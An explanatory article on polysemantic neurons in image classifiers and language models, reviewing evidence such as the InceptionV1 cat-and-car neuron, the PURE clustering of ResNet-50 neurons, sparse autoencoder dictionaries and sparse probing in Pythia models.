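# Polysemantic neurons in vision and language models: the empirical evidence

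## What is a polysemantic neuron, and how would one recognise it?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds strongly to seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a language model, one neuron may respond to both academic citations and Korean text. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one kind of input.

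Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's outputs by the computations inside it. Neurons are the obvious place to start because anyone with a copy of the network can record the number each one produces. If each number tracked one recognisable thing, a researcher could follow a computation from neuron to neuron and describe every step in words. A polysemantic neuron prevents this because its number may mean, for example, either "cat" or "car". Much of the field concluded that neurons mixed too many meanings to interpret, and turned to training second networks that translate them into units with clearer meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can study the neurons directly after all. Estimates of how many neurons have one clear meaning range from about 2% to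 about 90%, and much of that gap comes from differences in what people count.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, x, and puts out a single number, its activation a:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each input, learned in training. The product w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b shifts this total, and f is the activation function, a simple curve. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose w = (3, −4) and b = −1. The input (2, 1) gives 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. The input (1, 1) gives 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the neuron fires on inputs that point far enough along it.

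In a vision network, a neuron is usually a channel. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one neuron produces a map of activations.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers take turns adding to this stream. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP layer processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. A single MLP neuron takes the current stream as its x, computes a, and adds a times its own fixed output vector, w_out, back into the stream.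 Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a stream of 2,560 numbers and 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, or about 348,000 neurons in all.

Any direction in the space of activations could in principle carry a meaning, but the neurons' axes are special because f acts on each neuron separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for directions in it. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. So there is some reason to expect meanings to line up with MLP neurons, though they may not.

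### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many current language models use a more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, describe the gated design called SwiGLU, which the Llama and OLMo models use; Gemma has a close relative. A gated neuron has two weight vectors on the input side:

a = SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_up·x), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

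Write g for the first product and u for the second. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. It returns a large positive g almost unchanged and squashes a strongly negative g to nearly zero. Nothing squashes u, so u keeps its sign. Some numbers make the consequence plain:

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | 0.2 |

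A gated neuron can have strongly positive or negative activations, and these two signs are its poles. A ReLU neuron's activations are never negative, so it has only the positive pole.

The two poles can be unrelated. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain why in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g × u and increases fastest when the input moves in the direction u·w_gate + g·w_up. If g and u are of similar size, that direction is roughly the sum of the two weight vectors when u is positive and their difference when u is negative. In the models they surveyed, the sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular, so one can infer almost nothing about one pole from a list of what excites the other. They also found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

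A negative activation adds w_out to the stream with its sign reversed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds the token "John" to the stream for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so anyone who collected only its largest positive activations would miss both uses.

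The statistics also depend on whether one counts poles or whole neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the claim in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of poles have one main job. A neuron with a single, different job on each side would count as two clean poles, but as one mixed neuron if whole neurons were counted.

### What counts as one meaning

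A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "French text" or "dog snout". Elhage and colleagues imagined an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for a single feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In real models, they found some neurons like that and others that respond to several unrelated features. They considered three definitions of "feature" and wrote with one of them in mind, but did not commit to it.

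Most papers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several features that appear unrelated, but whether they appear unrelated depends on the observer. If a neuron fires on thermometer readings and on football scores, one researcher might record two features and another just one, "a number that will soon change". Tigges and colleagues make the same point about neurons in general, noting that the label can depend on what someone accepts as a single concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour concerning both. This excludes a neuron that responds weakly to a second topic with no effect on what the model does. The stricter definition also takes far more work to apply, because it requires an experiment on each concept and not just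 a look at some examples.

Both definitions describe something that a researcher can observe. Superposition is a proposed explanation of it, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in many features. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with, but the interference stays low if few features are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in very small networks. When they made a network compress five features into two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were often present together, and kept more when each feature was rare. It is still an open question whether large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and note that finding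 polysemantic neurons does not prove it. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, the image network from which the early examples came.

The superposition hypothesis strongly influenced the field's tools. If features lie in overlapping directions, researchers have to recover those directions before they can interpret them, and they usually do this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes in a layer's activations and rewrites them as a combination of entries from a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than the layer has neurons. It is trained to reproduce the original activations accurately while using only a few entries each time. Researchers then interpret the entries instead of the neurons. Many entries are easier to describe than single neurons, but that does not settle the argument about superposition because,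 as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable entries even where there is no superposition.

### Three kinds of evidence

The most common way to find out what makes a neuron fire is to run the network over a large dataset and keep the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly, called its top-activating examples. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens and kept the 16 most extreme cases for each combination of signs of g and u. A person or another language model then looks for what the examples share. For vision networks, researchers also use feature visualization, in which an optimizer starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. The resulting image does not depend on which photographs were in the dataset, but it may show only one of several things that excite the neuron, or blend them.

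A neuron's weights can be inspected without any data. The input weights show which directions in the residual stream activate it, and the output weights show what it adds. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the two in 12 language models and found that a large proportion of neurons strengthen or remove the same direction they detect. Researchers can also trace a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. This may show that two firings on very different texts have the same causes upstream and the same effects downstream, in which case they belong to one mode of the neuron.

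In an ablation, a researcher switches a neuron off by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, then measures how the model's predictions change. This is the most direct test of whether the neuron's firing matters, but a small change does not always mean a small role, because other parts of the network sometimes make up for a missing component.

These methods can disagree about the same neuron. Gerstner and Schütze examined one in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the word "again". Its two input vectors resemble each other and point away from "again", so from the weights alone they expected g and u to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But in 67.7% of cases g was positive and u negative, which makes the activation negative, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no pattern when both were positive.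 The strongest examples clustered around places where "again" was a plausible next word only when both were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. A list of the neuron's top positive activations, the standard evidence for older models, would have made it look meaningless.

### Where to draw the line

Even a single kind of evidence can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a neuron is polysemantic, depending on how many firings one examines. For example, an invented neuron fires 500 times in some body of text, always on the same pole, on text about chess, recipes and software licences. To keep the arithmetic simple, all firings within a band have the same activation.

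| Firings, strongest first | Activation of each | Chess | Recipes | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 to 100 | 6 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 101 to 500 | 2 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| **Share of all firings, by count** | | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| **Share of summed activation** | | 39% | 35% | 26% |

The 20 strongest examples are all about chess, so someone who reads only those would record a monosemantic neuron. Chess accounts for 70 of the top 100, and someone who reads that many might write "chess, with some noise". Over all 500 firings, however, chess is the least common of the three topics, with 110 cases against 220 for recipes and 170 for licences.

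Weighting by strength puts chess back in first place, with 20 × 10 + 50 × 6 + 40 × 2 = 580 out of a total of 1,480, or 39%. Squaring the activations first, which is roughly what measures based on squared error do, raises its share to 61%. These figures differ only in how they weight the same neuron's activations. "Chess neuron" and "polysemantic neuron" are both fair descriptions of the neuron, but they apply to different parts of its activation range.

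Real neurons show the same pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that excite one neuron and ten that excite another, then asked it which neuron another excerpt excited. When the excerpts were those that excited each neuron most, the language model scored about as well on neurons from Gemma 3 4B as on entries from a learned dictionary. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activation, its scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for dictionary entries.

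One way to choose the line is to count only the firings that the model depends on. Tigges and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks on each pass, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. On that view, the invented neuron is mostly about chess, and its 400 weakest firings hardly count.

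This is a good reason to give strong firings more weight, but it does not give a cut-off for any particular neuron. The experiment ranked neurons against one another on each token, so a firing of a given strength could be kept on one token and removed on the next. The 2.9% is also an average over a lot of text, so if the model relied on weak firings for something rare, such as the wording of software licences, removing them would barely change the average.

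## Which vision neurons respond to unrelated things?

A neuron can respond to very different pictures because they all belong to the same category. An image classifier has one output neuron for each category, and the one for "grocery store" should respond to a row of artichokes as well as to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called such neurons multifaceted and tried to visualize each facet separately. They used a close copy of AlexNet, an early eight-layer image classifier, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet.

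Feature visualization can blend a neuron's facets, for example by putting a piece of red pepper beside a piece of green one, so they gave the optimizer a separate starting image for each facet. They collected images from the neuron's category, recorded the 4,096 activations each image produced in the network's seventh layer, compressed these to two dimensions, and grouped the images into ten clusters. In each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started the optimizer from that blurry average instead of from noise. This produced separate pictures of red and green peppers. For the "bow tie" neuron, the facets included a tie on a white background, people wearing one, and cats wearing one.

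Hidden neurons, those in the layers before the output, are harder to judge because they have no category name to check their responses against. Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited each hidden neuron most. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers in the kind of object. In the sixth and seventh layers, many of the generated pictures seemed to blend quite different things. The picture for one sixth-layer neuron looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver.

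The neuron's 15 top-activating images included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe them best. They could not tell whether the neuron truly responded to a mixture. Their clusters may have been impure, so that one average already contained both a turtle and a diver. Or the neuron may combine different things, or stand for an abstract idea, because the layers above use it to recognise many categories. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible, but neither settled the question. We also can't tell from the images whether an empty blue sea would make the neuron fire.

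### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that convinced many researchers is number 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, another classifier trained on ImageNet. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented it as a strange mixture of ideas that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. It became the standard example through *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* denied that these had a subtle feature in common, and said the neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts.

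Their evidence was a variant of feature visualization that produces several pictures at once and pushes them apart. The optimizer starts with a batch of images. For each one, it records the activations a of all the channels in a layer and calculates how strongly each pair of channels, i and j, fires in the same places:

G[i, j] = sum over all positions (x, y) of a_i(x, y) × a_j(x, y)

The table of numbers G is a rough fingerprint of an image's textures and parts. The optimizer then compares the fingerprints of every two images, A and B, by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for fingerprints with the same proportions and 0 for fingerprints with nothing in common:

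diversity = − (sum of cos(G_A, G_B) over all pairs with A ≠ B)

At each step, the optimizer changes the pixels to raise both the neuron's activation and the diversity score. Two images of the same cat face would both excite the neuron but have a low diversity score, so the optimization favors changing one of them into something else that the neuron responds to.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, explains how a varied set of pictures that activate the neuron can test for a hidden likeness between cats and cars. If the neuron really detected sleekness, which cats and cars share, the set should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. If only cats and cars turn up, sleekness is a poor explanation.

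The method sometimes reveals a common theme. An ordinary visualization of neuron 143 in mixed4a seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set in *Feature Visualization* included pictures with no eyes, and one with edges curving the other way, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur. The set for a neuron in mixed5a likewise showed several types of ball. The set for 4e:55, however, contained cats, foxes and cars.

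This is evidence against some shared features, but it has gaps. A small batch of pictures cannot cover everything that excites a neuron. A person also has to notice what the pictures have in common, and people tend to name objects. G sums over positions, so it records which channels fire together but not where in the image. Two pictures could therefore count as very different while sharing an outline that nobody notices. The article acknowledges that rewarding difference can also add details unrelated to what excites the neuron, such as eyes, so some of the variety may come from the diversity score itself.

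A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that the observer may lack the concept that a direction represents. For example, someone who knew little thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracked a system's entropy and see only a mixture of unrelated things.

Olah and colleagues cited only feature visualization when they ruled out a common feature in cats and cars, but they offered seven kinds of evidence for neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. They collected visualizations and real photographs, drew artificial curves at chosen angles, and rotated images to see which neuron responded instead. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, checked how later neurons used the result, and rebuilt the detectors by setting all the weights by hand.

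### A V shape instead of a mixture

Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, rejected its account of neuron 4e:55 in October 2026. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both contain. An article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two changes in method that led to this conclusion.

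Cammarata's team adjusted the optimizer's settings to keep it close to the activation patterns that real images produce. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so an optimizer maximizing activation may add whiskers or fur that a picture does not need. The team also started looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, this suppression is visible only in the neuron's total before the ReLU is applied.

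According to Leiphone, the neuron fires on the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the noses of cars, and the V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Flames and fireboats are the kind of result sought but not found in the 2017 test. They are neither animals nor cars, and they correspond to the snakes and ferrets in the sleekness example. A V shape would also explain the foxes, which appeared in the 2017 pictures but not in the 2020 description. However, Leiphone's list does not include cat legs, the third item in *Zoom In*. Keeping an optimizer close to real images makes the pictures more realistic but, as *Feature Visualization* explains, also more likely to include things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects.

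The two accounts predict different results in experiments like those on the curve detectors. If the neuron detects V shapes, a plain V drawn on a grey background should excite it, and widening or rounding the V should gradually weaken the response. A cat photographed from an angle that shows no V should have little effect, even if its eyes and whiskers are visible. If the neuron is a mixture, whiskers and shiny bonnets should excite it without a V, and a bare V should have little effect. Both accounts could also be partly right, with a V outline producing some of the response and fur and metal each adding to it.

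### A car detector spread over dog neurons

The second influential example in *Zoom In* was a circuit. In the layer mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. They expected another car neuron in the next layer. Instead, the car detector fed into a number of neurons that seemed to be mainly for other things, especially dogs.

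They took this as a sign that mixed neurons were "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others one layer later. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, a mixed neuron might have been hard to avoid. They called this superposition and believed it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they do not appear together.

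For example, suppose four neurons in a middle layer each fire at strength 1 for a different breed of dog, and all four fire at strength 1 for a car. A picture of the first breed produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and a picture of a car produces (1, 1, 1, 1). A neuron in a later layer could add the four activations and subtract 2. For the dog, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. For the car, it is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron fires. The later neuron can therefore detect the car even though no single neuron in the middle layer stands for "car".

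So the superposition account needs two sets of weights, one that spreads the car signal across neurons and one that collects it again. *Zoom In* described the first set and presented the rest of the account as a belief about why a network would do this.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks the collecting step does not exist and that "nothing reads that combination". On this view, the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only example they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other circuit of the right form published since.

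Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on the left and right. Visualizations had shown dogs because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. Once an optimizer starts to produce a dog, it tends to keep producing one. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in 2016, when the optimizer produced a yellow dog from starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck.

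Leiphone's account seems to conflict with the essay on one detail. It describes the car signal as flowing from these camera-facing neurons into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. If so, later parts of the network do use the information these neurons carry. They must, because InceptionV1 recognises cars and has no residual stream through which information about a car could bypass a layer.

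The two statements are compatible if later neurons treat "faces the camera" as one clue among several, to be combined with others such as wheels. This differs from adding up dog neurons to recover a car signal stored in them. In terms of the arithmetic above, the question is whether some later neuron's weights match the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) because that pattern means "car", or whether later neurons use each of the four for what it detects.

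A photograph of a car from the side would better distinguish these accounts than ablation alone. The car still has wheels below windows, so it could excite the car detector in mixed4c, and under superposition the signal should then spread to the dog neurons as before. If the dog neurons instead respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, a side view should hardly excite them, but the front of a bus or a building should excite them. Both accounts predict that the network gets worse at recognising cars when the neurons are off, so ablation alone would not decide between them.

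Even if Cammarata is right about this circuit, that rules out only one example of superposition, and there may be others. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata acknowledges it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. It also quotes critics of the essay as a whole, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers it little more than a hunch.

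### Lipstick and wild boars

Both of these disputes depend partly on which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) built a method around that question in *PURE*. They studied ResNets, a later family of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and mainly the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. They assumed that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet, one for each of its meanings. If so, the pictures that excite it should fall into groups according to which circuit was active.

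For a neuron k, the method begins with the 100 images that excite it most. For each image, it estimates how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

R_i = A_i × (∂A_k / ∂A_i)

A_i is the activation of the lower neuron, and the second factor is the rate at which k's activation changes with A_i. If a single layer of weights and a ReLU connect the two neurons, and k is firing, this rate is the weight between them. Each image has a list of contributions, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the lists into two groups. The researchers treat each group as a "virtual neuron" and assign any new image to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

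A hypothetical neuron shows why they use contributions instead of plain activations. Its three inputs detect gloss, bristles and sky, and have weights of 2, 2 and 0.

| Photograph | Activations (gloss, bristles, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick in a studio | 5, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Lipstick under an open sky | 5, 0, 9 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Boar under an open sky | 0, 5, 9 | 0, 10, 0 |

The outdoor lipstick's activations are closer to the boar's (a distance of about 7.1) than to the other lipstick's (9), because both outdoor photographs contain a lot of sky. But the sky doesn't affect the neuron, so once we include the weights, the two lipsticks are identical and the boar is about 14.1 away from both. Dreyer and colleagues found the same problem in a real neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. An earlier method, which clusters images by the activations of the neuron's whole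 layer, placed similar horizons far apart when the pictures also contained different things, such as aeroplanes or boats.

In ResNet-50, neuron 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. The method separated the two meanings of each neuron, but the researchers chose these examples because they separate well. They also examined five randomly chosen neurons and judged three of them polysemantic, one with apparently three meanings.

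The clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even for a neuron with a single meaning, so a split alone doesn't show that a neuron has two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues therefore checked whether images in different groups looked less alike than images in the same group. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. By that measure, their groups were better separated than those from the earlier method, and nearly as well separated as groups made by comparing the cropped images directly with DINOv2, an image model.

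CLIP can miss a feature that different objects share. Neuron 271, for example, seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. Grouping the pictures by CLIP similarity separates the windmills from the dogs, while grouping them by the contributions from the layer below puts them together. Dreyer and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of using CLIP to measure similarity. A person who sorted the pictures by object would make the same mistake and count the neuron as polysemantic.

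The wording of a description can also affect how unrelated a neuron's images seem. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite neuron 1506 as an example of polysemanticity and describe its images as clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues, apparently describing the same neuron, mention white spots on dark circular objects or on bird wings, and call these groups "more related" than lipstick and boars. The first description lists three unrelated kinds of object, while the second starts with a visual pattern they share. The two papers also differ over neuron 696. Solinsky and Pakhomov report hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, while Dreyer and colleagues report dog faces and text or horizontal lines.

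Circuits are firmer evidence than such descriptions, but separate inputs do not prove that a neuron's two meanings are unrelated. InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Olah and colleagues traced both into later neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. They distinguished these later neurons from polysemantic ones, whose inputs are not related in this way. A method that groups images by which of a neuron's inputs they activate could split a dog-head neuron in two, although most people would say that it detects one thing.

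The same calculation could help show what the cat-and-car neuron detects. If cats and cars excite it through the same neurons in the layer below, and those neurons respond to converging edges, that would strongly support the V shape. If cats excite it through whisker detectors and cars through detectors of shiny metal, the original description would be much more plausible. Lipsticks and boars excite neuron 1929 through different lower neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues do not suggest any shape that the two have in common.

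## Which language-model neurons fire on unrelated text?

The standard example from a language model is a neuron that fires on four unrelated kinds of text: academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the code-like text a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found it in a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, program code, emails and web forums.

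Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the work, used this neuron to support the general claim that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". The neuron comes from a model that was tiny even by 2023 standards and used ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative.

### Looking below the strongest firings

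Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on top-activating examples, so they divided the range between zero and a neuron's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of them then wrote an interpretation and scored how well it fit the examples in each interval, without knowing whether they came from a neuron or from an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. Neurons scored much lower than dictionary entries.

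Strong firings are rare, so sampling by interval still gives them more weight than a random sample would. The invented neuron that fires on chess, recipes and software licences has three levels of activation. If these are the intervals, chess makes up 100% of the top one, 62.5% of the middle one and 10% of the lowest. Equal samples from each would be 57.5% chess overall, although chess accounts for only 22% of all firings.

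### Dividing one neuron's activation among features

The sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations of all 512 neurons, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one dictionary entry, a fixed list of 512 numbers. Each f is a nonnegative number measuring how active that entry is on the current token, and b is a constant. A training penalty proportional to the sum of the f's keeps most of them at zero on any token. A single neuron's activation is therefore approximately a constant plus contributions from the few active entries.

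To see how this separates two meanings, suppose a layer has three neurons and b is zero. The entry for citations has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the entry for Korean has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A citation produces the activations (3, 4, 0), and Korean text produces (3, 0, 4). The first neuron's activation is 3 both times, so only the other two neurons distinguish the citation from the Korean text. Setting the citation entry to 5 reproduces the first set of activations exactly, and setting the Korean entry to 5 reproduces the second.

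Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and most closely studied one with 4,096 entries. They did not list the entries that share the neuron that fires on both citations and Korean text. Their worked examples start with an entry and look for the neuron that best matches it.

One entry fires on base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The neuron that matches it best, number 470, has an activation correlation of only 0.18 with it. This neuron also fires on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it raises the probability of other tokens, such as file name endings, more than that of base64. Another entry fires on DNA sequences written as long runs of A, C, G and T. DNA makes up only a tiny part of the text that activates the best-matching neuron, number 67. Someone inspecting the 512 neurons one at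 a time could easily have missed that the model detects DNA.

Some entries are very narrow. One fires mainly on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citation codes, and raises the probability of the full stop that comes next. Neel Nanda, who commented on the paper, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that 92% of entries drew on more than ten neurons. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of entries, and two to ten neurons for the other 4%.

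Some evidence suggests that these entries reflect how the model works and not just patterns in the text. The autoencoder was trained on the neurons' activations, not on their effects on the output, yet removing the DNA entry made the model worse at predicting DNA. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary, many of its entries fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The median dictionary entry had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Chance may explain part of that gap, because each entry had about eight times as many possible matches as each neuron.

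However, the division was incomplete. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues also suspected that some entries were still mixed at low activations.

They also trained models in which usually only one neuron fired at a time. This rules out superposition, which represents features as overlapping combinations of neurons, but the neurons still responded to several features. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token.

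If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise divides its prediction among the other three tokens. Its average loss is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even if A and B are unrelated.

### A neuron for six unrelated phrases

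The other influential example from 2023 is a neuron that fires on six unrelated short n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used it to illustrate polysemanticity in a study of seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had released in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They discuss neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model in most detail. In 300 million tokens of text, they found that it fires on the last word of "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", apparently the beginning of "International Covenant". In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* ("beauty"). Anyone who read only those 20 examples would probably have recorded it as a neuron for a German word, and would have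 missed its other phrases.

Detecting phrases in early layers is useful because tokens often don't match words or concepts. "Social security" is two tokens that mean something together that neither means alone, and even "Harvard" is split into "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. There are far more useful phrases than neurons, but phrases can share neurons with little interference because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token.

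### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons by sparse probing, which tests how well a few neurons can predict whether a feature is present. For compound words, it works like this:

1. **Label the feature.** They chose 21 compounds, including "social security", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each one, the design called for 2,000 passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word.
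2. **Choose k neurons.** They recorded every neuron's activation on the last token of each passage. The simplest of their selection methods takes the neurons whose average activation differs most between passages with the compound and passages without it.
3. **Train a classifier.** It may use only those k neurons. It gives each one a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts that the compound is present if the total is high enough.
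4. **Vary k and compare.** They tested each classifier on passages that they had kept out of training. If one neuron does as well as many, the feature may have its own neuron. If accuracy rises as k grows, several neurons carry information about it.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the classifier's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects:

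F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a neuron fires on 1,900 of the 2,000 passages ending in "social security" and on 1,000 of the other 8,000. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is about 66% (1,900 / 2,900), so its F1 is 0.78. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as one would expect if they also responded to other phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues give average scores for over 100 features of all kinds, including parts of speech and programming languages as well as compounds. The scores are for the best layer in each model:

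| Neurons used (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neurons found | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 |

On average, the best single neuron did nearly as well as the best eight. For compound words, many single neurons almost perfectly separated the compound from the other passages in the test.

But those passages all contained at least one of the compound's two words. On ordinary text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so a neuron can score very well on a probe and still be a poor detector of "social security" in general.

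### Three mixed neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer that fired on "social security" and mostly stayed inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each neuron also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But when they summed the three activations, the totals for "social security" were almost completely separate from those for every other token combination they observed.

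This works if the neurons share one phrase but differ in the others, as in this invented example:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| prime factors | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| living room | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

No threshold on neuron A's activation picks out "social security" without also picking out "prime factors", and B and C have the same problem with other phrases. A threshold of 10 on the sum of the three activations identifies "social security" every time.

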